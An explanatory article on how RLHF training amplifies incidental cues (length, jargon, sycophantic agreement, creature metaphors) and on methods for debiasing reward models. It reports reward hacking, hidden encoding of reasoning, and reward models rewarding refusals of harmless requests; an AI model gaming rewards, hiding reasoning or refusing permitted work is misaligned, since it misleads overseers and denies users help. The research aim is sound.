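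Game developers use large samples for this reason. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained agents to play a team sport. All teammates received the same reward, so an agent often got credit for a goal it had not contributed to. They increased the number of samples per update to prevent superstitions. They also blocked actions that were impossible at a given moment, and report that training was unstable until they did. They did not test the two measures separately.

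Large samples don't fully remove accidental credit. The policy changes after every update, so accidental credit early in training affects which answers it writes later. If a phrase spreads to every answer in a group, it gets no net credit that could remove it, because the advantages of those answers add up to zero. Tokens also share parameters, so an update that strengthens a playful tone can strengthen words that tend to go with it. Finally, the argument that accidental credit cancels out depends on the algorithm following the exact formula, and common algorithms do not follow it.

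### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. The credit per token is

(reward − group average) / (standard deviation × number of tokens).

The table shows the result for advantages of +1 and −1.

| Answer | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 per token | +0.0025 per token |
| Wrong | −0.01 per token | −0.0025 per token |

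A long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a short one does, so training discourages it less. Among correct answers, training favors the short ones. On questions that the policy mostly gets wrong, training favors longer answers overall, even though the reward does not depend on length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues fix this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of each answer's length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in a wrong answer gets −0.001, however long the answer is. They also stop dividing by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the answers get right. If one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 if four are correct, so the question with one correct answer counts about one and a half times as much.

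Liu, Chen and colleagues call the repaired method Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO by training a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward leveled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy. An automatic check of the final answer supplied the reward, so the difference came from the training algorithm and not from raters or a reward model. They also found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the published formula for PPO doesn't include it.

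The effect is probably not the main reason reasoning models write such long answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model. Correct answers had grown from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. A bias that favors length only in wrong answers should have lengthened wrong answers more than correct ones. The comparison is rough, because the two models get different questions wrong and a habit of writing at length could spread from wrong answers to correct ones.

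Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, also consider the effect modest in GRPO, because credit from correct and wrong answers roughly balances. They found a larger, opposite effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that discards more of the credit from wrong answers. Correct answers then dominate the updates, and the same division by length favors short ones. When they trained the same model with each algorithm under otherwise identical conditions, its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

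Their experiments suggest a way for an auditor to investigate why a policy has become wordy. The auditor can change only the algorithm or only the training questions. If the length of the answers changes, whatever was changed is at least part of the cause. Liu, Yin and colleagues also saw the data affect length. Under GSPO, answers shrank on one dataset but grew when they added harder mathematics problems.

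### Random rewards

If training can strengthen a habit that the reward doesn't favor, it might do so even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each answer a random reward of 1 or 0 while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

| Reward during training | Gain in accuracy |
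|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| A boxed final answer, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Much of the gain seems to come from the model writing Python code more often. Before this training, it already wrote code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracy figures had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain. That estimate may be too high, because the model may have used code mainly on easier problems. But making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15.0 points, which is better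 evidence that writing code helps.

The same habit is useless or harmful in other models. The Python opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, by 19.4 points. Random and other uninformative rewards generally did not improve the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested.

Random rewards shouldn't favor any habit on average, so Shao and colleagues looked for a cause in the algorithm. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one that starts at 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Shao and colleagues argue that this favors whatever the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable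 gain, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute it. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping turned off. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved without clipping, with accuracy rising from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before collapsing around step 150.

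They propose instead that random rewards help models that already get most answers right because correct answers lose less credit. With 16 answers, their formula for the average lost credit gives 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it also gives 1.75 when only 2 are correct. In every case, the loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given to the correct answers. The formula may help explain why results are steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why those models improve.

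Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training, and random rewards may have made it easier to retrieve memorized solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. According to the review, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test the model could not have memorized. Shao and colleagues similarly found that rewards other than correctness changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Chen, Li and colleagues reject the memorization explanation because their Llama model improved too, but they also write that its base and teacher models showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

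According to the review, the question is open. Whatever the mechanism, the random rewards contained no preference for code, so the habit came from the model's earlier training, and the last stage strengthened it. A developer can use random rewards as a control. If a cue spreads as much under them as under the real reward model, the reward model is probably not the cause.

The result somewhat resembles Staddon and Simmelhag's finding that pigeons fed on a timer all came to peck the feeder wall. In both cases, an existing tendency seems to have shaped the outcome more than chance did. The runs without clipping, whose outcomes varied, are closer to what Skinner described. But the pigeons probably pecked because they expected food, and nothing comparable explains the Python code. The pigeons were also never penalized, whereas GRPO turns about half of the random rewards into negative credit.

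### Habits that cost nothing

A useless habit can persist simply because dropping it would bring no extra reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Spurious Tool Use* with a model that could search the web or run Python. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. In some runs, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index.

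After training, the researchers put the tag on grade-school math problems, where searching is pointless. The model searched on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. A model trained without tags searched on 1.5% of the tagged problems and 0.1% of the untagged ones. The useless searches rarely led to a wrong answer, so a reward for correct answers did little to discourage them. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 points for each search or Python call that an AI judge labeled unnecessary, the difference between tagged and untagged problems disappeared.

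This habit came from the training prompts, which paired the tag with questions where searching helped. The reward did not depend on the habit's side effects. The association formed only for the task that the model was learning well. The model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but hardly changed on mathematics problems, where tags had little effect. The effect also depended on the tag's wording, as tags that suggested programming increased searching by at most 3.5 points, even on factual questions.

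A game-playing agent can pick up a habit that hurts its score. In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues describe a game in which the player can pay a banker 3 points and get 5 back after a delay. All five agents they trained learned to pay the banker, run to a far corner and wait there for the money. The best strategy was to wait next to the banker and reinvest at once. Some agents always chose the top corner and others the bottom, so chance seems to have determined the details of the habit, as Skinner thought it did for his birds.

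Bontrager and colleagues make the comparison with Skinner themselves. They suggest that the agent happened to be in the corner when an early payment arrived and never had much reason to stop going there. But the walk took about as long as the delay before payment, so it may have helped the agent predict when the money would come. If so, the habit was a clumsy way of keeping time, and only the choice of corner was superstitious. The game's scoring was accurate, so the habit arose in training, where the long delay made it hard to tell which action had earned the points.

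Language models that reason in writing before they answer may also keep useless steps, because training on final answers strengthens the reasoning that appeared in successful attempts, including any part that contributed nothing. Some researchers call these steps vestigial reasoning. In one experiment, a language model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to an undisclosed rule. When the experimenters later made it answer without reasoning first, most of its decisions stayed the same.

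That shows the reasoning was mostly unnecessary by the end, but it may have helped the model find the rule earlier in training. Skeptics also object that the clearest examples come from unusual settings, such as models tested under conditions unlike their training or models penalized in training for what they wrote in their reasoning. They expect ordinary training to remove most text that doesn't help. A length penalty would probably speed this up, though it could also push a model to pack information into wording that people can't follow. By the earlier argument, useless steps get no credit on average, so training doesn't consistently add or remove them unless they reduce the reward.

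### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented case in a commercial product, the reward did favor a cue, and the habit spread well beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI saw little cause for alarm at first, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

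The main clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose instructions called for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instructions explain part of the difference, since a playful style invites odd metaphors. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The answers were not matched pairs that differed only in those words, so some of the difference in scores may reflect a generally more playful style. The percentage also doesn't measure how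 much higher the scores were. Still, OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to creature metaphors, which would mean the problem started with the reward.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it can't directly explain the goblins in other answers. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if they tripled from 60 to 180 per 1,000 Nerdy answers, they would also have roughly tripled from 1 to 3 per 1,000 other answers. This suggests that the habit spread through the training of the policy, which uses the same parameters to produce both kinds of answer. An auditor who tested only the reward for ordinary conversations could have missed the cause.

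Reusing the model's answers probably made the habit stronger still. OpenAI describes the loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

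Reusing a model's answers as training data can undo the protection that reinforcement learning offers against useless words. In reinforcement learning, a bad answer containing "goblin" makes the model less likely to use the word, but a model trained to imitate selected answers copies whatever they contain. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

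OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

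The increase in GPT-5.5 fits the idea that the habit passed from one model to the next through reused answers. But OpenAI doesn't report whether GPT-5.5 also trained on the Nerdy reward before the reward was removed, so the reward may have contributed again. A developer could separate the two effects by training one copy of a model with the reward but not the reused answers, and another with the reused answers but not the reward.

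## Fixing the comparison data

A developer who has traced a cue to the training comparisons can ask raters different questions, choose different pairs, add constructed pairs, or reweight existing pairs. Changing the questions mainly reduces rater bias. The other three methods can offset both rater bias and misassigned credit, but most of them do not distinguish between the two, so they can also remove a justified preference.

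### Asking raters separate questions

A rater asked only which answer is better can mix correctness with length and tone. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected separate ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity alongside overall helpfulness, so that models would not learn to prefer answers just because they are long. Its follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (2024), used the same five ratings on new answers. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in the first dataset and 0.06 in the second.

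The researchers read the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced raters less. But the separate questions can't explain the drop, because both datasets used them. The second dataset's answers came from stronger models and were three times as long on average. At least three people rated each answer instead of one, and each person rated both answers to a prompt in turn. Any of these changes could have lowered the correlation. A cleaner test would be to show the same answers to two groups of raters and ask only one group for separate ratings.

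Raters may also fail to judge the qualities separately. Correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 in *HelpSteer2*, perhaps because wrong answers are rarely helpful, or perhaps because raters based both ratings on one overall impression. Hosking and Blunsom add that complex language can make a writer seem knowledgeable and the content seem true. Asking a separate question about correctness does not help a rater whom the language has misled.

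High agreement between raters does not rule out a shared bias toward incidental cues. Agreement about helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines helped, but the team and its contractor also discarded about half of all annotations, partly for disagreeing with the others. This filter does not remove a bias that all the raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, because their ratings still agree.

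The wording of a verbosity question matters too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has raters judge length against what the prompt calls for, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct and a "yes" with an explanation is verbose. That fits the definition of an incidental cue. But under the same guideline, an answer is verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". A developer who wants to discourage only padding needs a separate question about repetition and irrelevance.

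Separate ratings do let the developer decide what to reward. The *HelpSteer2* reward model predicts all five ratings, and for PPO training the researchers combined three of them:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

The policy's answers averaged 1,514 characters before training and 1,497 after, so training did not lengthen them. The weak correlation between length and helpfulness in the ratings probably did more to prevent this than leaving verbosity out of the formula, because the reward model can still use length to predict helpfulness.

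### Balancing pairs by length

Many biases reflect ordinary human judgment and are hard to remove while collecting data, according to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot arena. A developer can keep the labels as they are and change the mix of answer pairs. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) sorts pairs into buckets by difference in length and balances each bucket so that the longer answer wins about as often as it loses, and narrower buckets remove more of the length bias.

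Suppose a bucket holds 1,000 pairs and the longer answer wins 600 of them. Balancing keeps all 400 pairs that the shorter answer won and a random 400 of the 600 that the longer answer won. What this does to the cue weight depends on why the longer answers were winning:

- If the two answers are equally good and raters simply like length, the remaining labels split evenly. The bias is gone.
- If raters ignore length and the longer answers were better on average, the remaining labels penalize length. Pairs of equal quality originally split 50 to 50, but balancing drops a third of the longer answers' wins, so those pairs now favor the shorter answer 60 to 40.

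In both cases, balancing subtracts log(600/400), or 0.41, from the log-odds that the longer answer wins. This is appropriate when raters favor longer answers because of bias, but it can overcorrect when longer answers tend to be better. Balancing on a separate measure of quality, as in the retraining test described earlier, avoids this overcorrection.

The overcorrection seems to happen in practice. In the experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, length balancing was one of the two methods that failed more often on prompts calling for a longer answer, and it also lowered overall accuracy. The risk is greatest where good answers need to be long. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which tests judgments of legal writing, about 66% of the margin by which people's preferences beat chance was associated with length. The researchers stress that the association need not be bias, since careful legal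 analysis covers more exceptions.

Balancing can also fail to remove length bias, as Singhal and colleagues found when they balanced their data. They attribute the remaining bias to the easy pairs mentioned earlier. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balancing with a length penalty in the training loss.

### Adding the cue to rejected answers

Constructed pairs can show the reward model combinations that are rare in ordinary data, such as a bad answer full of technical terms. This technique is known as counterfactual data augmentation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies it in four steps:

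1. Label both answers in each training pair for the cue, using a language model or a simple count.
2. Take pairs in which neither answer has the cue and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The chosen answer stays as it was and still counts as better.
3. For some cues, add ordinary chatbot comparisons so that the training data do not become too unusual.
4. Fine-tune the existing reward model on the result.

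Each cue needed only 500 to 1,000 constructed pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, on the matched pairs the study had used to compare reward models with people.

| Cue | Change in how often reward models prefer the cue | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 ± 13 | −22.7 ± 13 |
| Jargon | −25.8 ± 13 | −17.0 ± 14 |
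| Length | −15.2 ± 15 | −3.4 ± 14 |
| Lists | −10.0 ± 10 | +4.7 ± 10 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 ± 15 | +3.8 ± 15 |

The method worked best for vagueness and jargon, which the reward models had favored more than people did. The models had not favored lists or sycophancy more than people did, so any reduction there moved them further from people's preferences. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

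In these pairs the answer with the cue always loses. Adding them can offset either rater bias or misassigned credit, but nothing in the data limits how far the reward model shifts against the cue. A developer should first check that the reward model favors the cue more than careful raters do, and then add pairs gradually.

### Separating length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers, either keeping the content and matching the other answer's length, or keeping the length and changing the content, for example by removing details. This produced about 945,000 comparisons.

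Next they looked for preferences that depended on length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length. They counted this as a flip, and called a pair length-biased when more than half of its same-content rewrites caused one. By this definition, 47.4% of pairs were length-biased. From these they built 412,286 training pairs to train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and A to a version of A with the same length and worse content.

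Kim and colleagues set aside the original labels for the flipped pairs and use a reward model to label the pairs instead. They assume that the model's preferences reflect content once length is equal. The method is aimed at credit wrongly given for length, and it can pass on any other biases the model has, such as a preference for bold type or a confident tone.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The first column of figures covers comparisons in which people voted for the much shorter answer.

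| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Average on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters | 24.8% | 49.7% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 49.3% | 50.6% |

Full fine-tuning removed the preference for longer answers, but random guessing would also score 50% in both columns. The paper concludes that the method reduces length bias without harming general performance, although this model's general performance was already weak.

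The policy results are more encouraging. A policy trained by PPO with the original reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.0% against a fixed opponent. A policy trained with the fully fine-tuned reward model won 37.2%, and its answers were 45% shorter. The unadjusted win rate rose less, from 28.5% to 32.6%. Brevity alone does not explain the gain, because a policy trained with a rival method wrote equally short answers and won only 12.2%.

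The lighter fine-tuning may have failed because both answers in a constructed pair have about the same length, so a bonus for length adds about the same amount to each score and barely changes the loss. Training on such pairs avoids teaching a new length bias but doesn't directly reduce an existing one. Full fine-tuning may have overwritten the old bias along with much else.

### Ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the cue, with the winner picked at random. Ties do put direct pressure on an existing bias. If the reward model scores the answer with the cue m points higher, the average loss over the two possible labels is

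½ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log(1 + e^m).

This is lowest when m is 0. The push toward 0 is ½ tanh(m/2), which is 0.38 when m is 2, 0.12 when m is 0.5 and 0 when m is 0. The correction therefore stops when m reaches 0, whereas a label that always goes against the cue would keep pushing the score down.

Ties counter both rater bias and misassigned credit, but they pull the cue weight toward zero even if careful raters like the cue. A developer could instead have careful raters label the pairs. If those raters give the cue a weight of 0.3, the answer with the cue will win about 57% of the time, and training on the pairs will pull the reward model's cue weight toward 0.3.

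Some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) rank them by how far apart the current model scores the two answers, which requires only scoring the answers. They tested this on a small Llama model trained directly on preferences. In one task the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1% when they chose the ties with the largest gaps and 74.6% when they chose at random. In a task with emojis as the cue, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

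The researchers could easily construct ties in these tasks by swapping a field in a hotel's profile or deleting an emoji. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties for ordinary text, where adding or removing a cue can change the answer's quality.

### Reweighting existing pairs

Reweighting requires no new answers or labels. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimate how each training pair affects a reward model's results on RM-Bench, the test that crosses style with correctness. They then change the weights of the pairs and train again:

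1. Train a reward model on the original data, here 74,508 pairs.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data fairly well.
3. For each training pair, check whether the copies that fit it better also do better on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. If they do better on Hard, giving the pair more weight should help there.
4. Calculate the smallest change in the weights that should lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy, where style favors the right answer.
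5. Train a new reward model with those weights. If a weight is negative, swap the pair's label and use the weight's absolute value. This happened to 5.3% of pairs.

Over five runs, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test that the researchers also consulted when choosing their settings, fell by 1.4 points.

To test whether a simpler rule would work as well, they also weighted pairs by length alone, giving less weight to pairs in which the chosen answer was longer. The table compares single runs. The cue weight is half the difference between the Easy and Hard log-odds, and discriminability is half their sum.

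| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Cue weight | Discriminability | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | −0.55 | 0.40 | 64.6 |

Patterning removed about three fifths of the cue weight. The length-only rule had the highest accuracy on Hard, but only because it turned a preference for style into a penalty. The rule might do better at a lower strength, which the researchers did not try. Discriminability fell in both cases, although accuracy on Normal, where the styles match, fell much less. The half-sum probably exaggerates the loss because it pools tasks that changed by very different amounts.

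Over the five runs, the cue weight fell from 1.55 to about 0 in chat and from 1.68 to 0.92 in mathematics, and stayed at 0.94 in code. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, it fell from 1.08 to −1.01. The right response to these requests is to help, and the wrong one is usually a short refusal. The new reward model often scored the refusal higher, and its Easy accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

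Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which raters rejected a short refusal and chose an answer at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers reset the weights to 1, Easy accuracy on these requests recovered to 83.0% and the gain on Hard remained. Setting a separate target for each kind of task kept Easy accuracy at 94.6%, but the gain on Hard shrank to 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

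Patterning can offset both rater bias and misassigned credit because it weights each pair only by its effect on the benchmark. The benchmark must therefore rank answers correctly, and a gain on the benchmark used to set the weights is weaker evidence than a gain on a new test. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each set of weights required a full training run. A developer can spread this computation over related models by reusing the weights. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model.

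Collecting better data has a different effect, since most of Skywork-Reward-V2's gain on Hard came from distinguishing better responses from worse ones more accurately, rather than from a smaller cue weight.

### Side effects of rewriting

The quality of constructed pairs depends on the rewriter. Reber and colleagues found that a language model asked to rewrite a question would often answer it instead. When they asked it to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative in tone, its rewrite included the phrase "annoyingly the same size". A reward model trained on such text may learn to avoid odd wording instead of the intended cue.

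Automatic checks may not catch these errors. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that each rewrite had changed only what it should, and it removed fewer than 1% of them. Either GPT-4o-mini rarely made these errors or the classifier missed many of them.

The rewriter's own style can also become a cue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalizing GPT-4o's phrasing. The study's matched pairs would not reveal this, because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in each. One remedy is to have the same language model paraphrase the chosen answer without adding the cue.

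### Cues that remain

Comparison pairs built to counter length bias don't correct for cues that developers haven't thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find such cues first. It generates descriptions of what seems to drive a reward model's preferences, then adds each suspected cue to rejected answers and fine-tunes the reward model on the results. This method can find cues that developers would not have listed, but only if those cues affect the examples it examines.

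Patterning may fail to remove a cue even when the developer has named it. RM-Bench varies both length and formatting, so patterning should have corrected for both. Across all training pairs, it gave slightly lower weights to those whose chosen answer had more lists or headings. This relationship almost disappeared among pairs of similar length, which suggests that patterning had mostly corrected for length.

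## Fixing the reward model or its scores

A developer can also keep the comparison pairs and change how the reward model learns from them, or correct a finished reward model that another team trained. Like most changes to the data, these corrections usually reduce the weight of a cue whatever its source, and the main difficulty is reducing it by the right amount.

### Separate heads for quality and length

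The last layer of a reward model, its head, turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. *ODIN* (2024) gives the model two heads, one for quality (q) and one for length (ℓ), and trains their sum to predict the raters' choices. For each batch of pairs, the loss is

−log σ([q + ℓ](chosen) − [q + ℓ](rejected)) + |ρ(q, length)| − ρ(ℓ, length),

where ρ is the correlation across the answers in the batch. The second term pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward 0, and the third pushes the length head's toward 1. The length head can then explain whatever part of the choices length predicts, which leaves the rest to the quality head. For reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length head.

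The extra head takes almost no compute to run, but the reward model needs a full round of training. In the experiments, the quality head's scores had almost no correlation with length. Policies trained on those scores beat policies trained on ordinary rewards at the same answer length, even when the ordinary setup also had a tuned length penalty and a cap on rewards.

An extra head can also target formatting. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues add a head that reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of answers to it. They then subtract this prediction from each answer's score. For one prompt asking for an advertising phrase, the ordinary reward model ranked a technology article first (−3.01) and an advertisement second (−3.15), while the new one ranked the advertisement first (−4.19 against −5.76). The subtraction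 can't have changed the ranking, because it takes the same amount from every answer to a prompt, so the extra training term that goes with the new head must have changed the reward model itself.

### Penalizing any dependence on a cue

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line trend. If short, medium and long answers average 1, 2 and 1 points, the correlation is zero, but a policy would still learn to write medium-length answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore compare whole distributions of scores. They sort answers into bins by the amount of the cue and add a penalty to the usual loss:

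λ × (sum over all pairs of bins of the distance between their score distributions).

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic that is zero when two distributions match. The penalty has an unconditional version, which compares all the answers in one bin with all those in another, and a conditional version, which compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

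The choice between the unconditional and conditional penalties matters when a cue correlates with quality. Suppose raters judge only quality and choose 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones. A perfect reward model that gives 1 to every chosen answer and 0 to every rejected one would then average 0.7 on long answers and 0.3 on short ones, so the unconditional penalty would punish it despite its lack of bias. The conditional penalty would be zero, because scores don't vary with length among the chosen answers or among the rejected ones. But it would also be zero for a reward model that perfectly copied raters who preferred long answers, so it is better suited to correcting a model that mistakes a cue for the reason behind raters' choices than to correcting the raters' own bias.

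To test the method on agreement, the researchers built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained policies by PPO and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the experiment shows only that the penalty can suppress a phrase, not whether a reward model can learn to agree only with users who are right.

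Suppressing a cue can also lower accuracy. In one test on movie reviews, every positive review in the training data was linked to a single topic, such as music. The conditional penalty cut the resulting bias from 13.5 to 2.9 on the study's scale, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74.0% to 55.7%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88.4% but left the bias at 9.5. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty improved both bias and accuracy, so a developer would have to try both penalties on each dataset.

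### Fitting a curve to length

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the shape of the length bias before they remove it. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model and let it absorb the bias.
2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length to predict the reward model's score.
3. Continue training the reward model on the raters' choices, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so the predictions keep up as the bias changes.

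The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token would overcorrect beyond that point. At 0.25 points per 100 tokens, for example, a 400-token answer would lose 0.75 points relative to a 100-token one, although the bias is nearly the same for both.

The table shows accuracy on human preference pairs for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns use the same log-odds calculation as before, but their values are rough because the two responses in an ordinary pair can also differ in quality.

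| Reward model | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Cue weight | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 0.19 | 0.84 |

FiMi-RM removed about two thirds of the cue weight with almost no loss of discriminability. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, FiMi-RM's picks averaged 125 tokens, compared with 148 for the ordinary model's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

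### Subtracting a length trend from finished scores

All of these methods train the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, need only a set of answers with their scores. They treat each score as true quality plus a bonus that depends on length, and estimate the bonus as the average score of answers of similar length. The corrected gap between two answers is

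[r(A) − r(B)] − [m(length of A) − m(length of B)],

where m is that average. Here is an invented example with four answers, two of them short and two long.

| Answer | Words | Score | Average at similar length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | 120 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| C | 300 | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| D | 320 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The correction changes the ranking from C, D, A, B to A, C, D, B. A real correction uses thousands of answers. The more refined version fits a short line around each length, giving nearby answers more weight and outliers less. It corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor and raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points.

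The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If C and D scored higher because the user wanted detail, the correction would still remove their lead. The method also pools answers to different prompts. In the earlier example of a short-answer question and an essay, the reward model gave the shorter answer to each prompt a higher score, but the pooled scores rose by half a point per 100 words. Subtracting that trend would widen the shorter essay's lead from 0.2 to 0.7 points.

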